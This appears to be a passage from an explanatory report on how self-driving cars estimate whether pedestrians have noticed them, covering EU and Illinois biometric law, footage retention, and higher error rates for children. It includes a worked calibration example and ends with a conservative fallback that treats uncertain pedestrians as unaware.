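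The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Read literally, this could include software that infers from a pedestrian's face that she intends to cross. But the Act's introductory text excludes simply detecting gestures and movements unless the purpose is to infer emotions, and the Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to vehicle approval law. So it is uncertain how far the Act applies to a car's forecasts.

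In Illinois, a private company needs a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and a passing car can't get one from a pedestrian. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that cannot identify anyone. The ruling favours software that works out a pedestrian's head angle inside the car and discards the image at once.

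Discarding camera footage weakens the safety case, because engineers need it to investigate near misses. Public driving datasets such as nuScenes blur faces, which protects the people shown but removes much of the evidence about where they were looking. A compromise is to keep footage only from hard braking and near misses, delete it after a fixed period and restrict who can see it, though police can still seek whatever the company keeps.

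### Unequal error rates

In the calibration example, suppose that 300 of the 6,000 people rated 99% likely to have noticed the car were children, and that 90 of those children had not noticed it. That leaves 150 unaware people among the 5,700 adults. So 2.6% of the adults and 30% of the children were unaware, although the software put the chance at 1% for both groups.

Errors can begin earlier, at detection. *Bias Behind the Wheel* tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults. When the car detects a child late, the awareness estimator also has less time to work.

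The British draft principles would require AVs to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A developer can't show that it meets this requirement without knowing which pedestrians belong to which group, so it needs data on age, disability and skin colour, some of which has the strictest legal protection. Recruiting volunteers for staged tests avoids collecting that data from passers-by, but it is slow because each group needs its own 750 people, and the developer would have to find enough wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and children whose parents agree.

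Where there is too little data on a group of people, it is safer for the car to ignore signs that someone in that group has seen it. If the car treats every child as unaware of it, it doesn't need to estimate where a child is looking. It still has to recognise that the person is a child, and if it can't tell, it should treat that person as unaware too.
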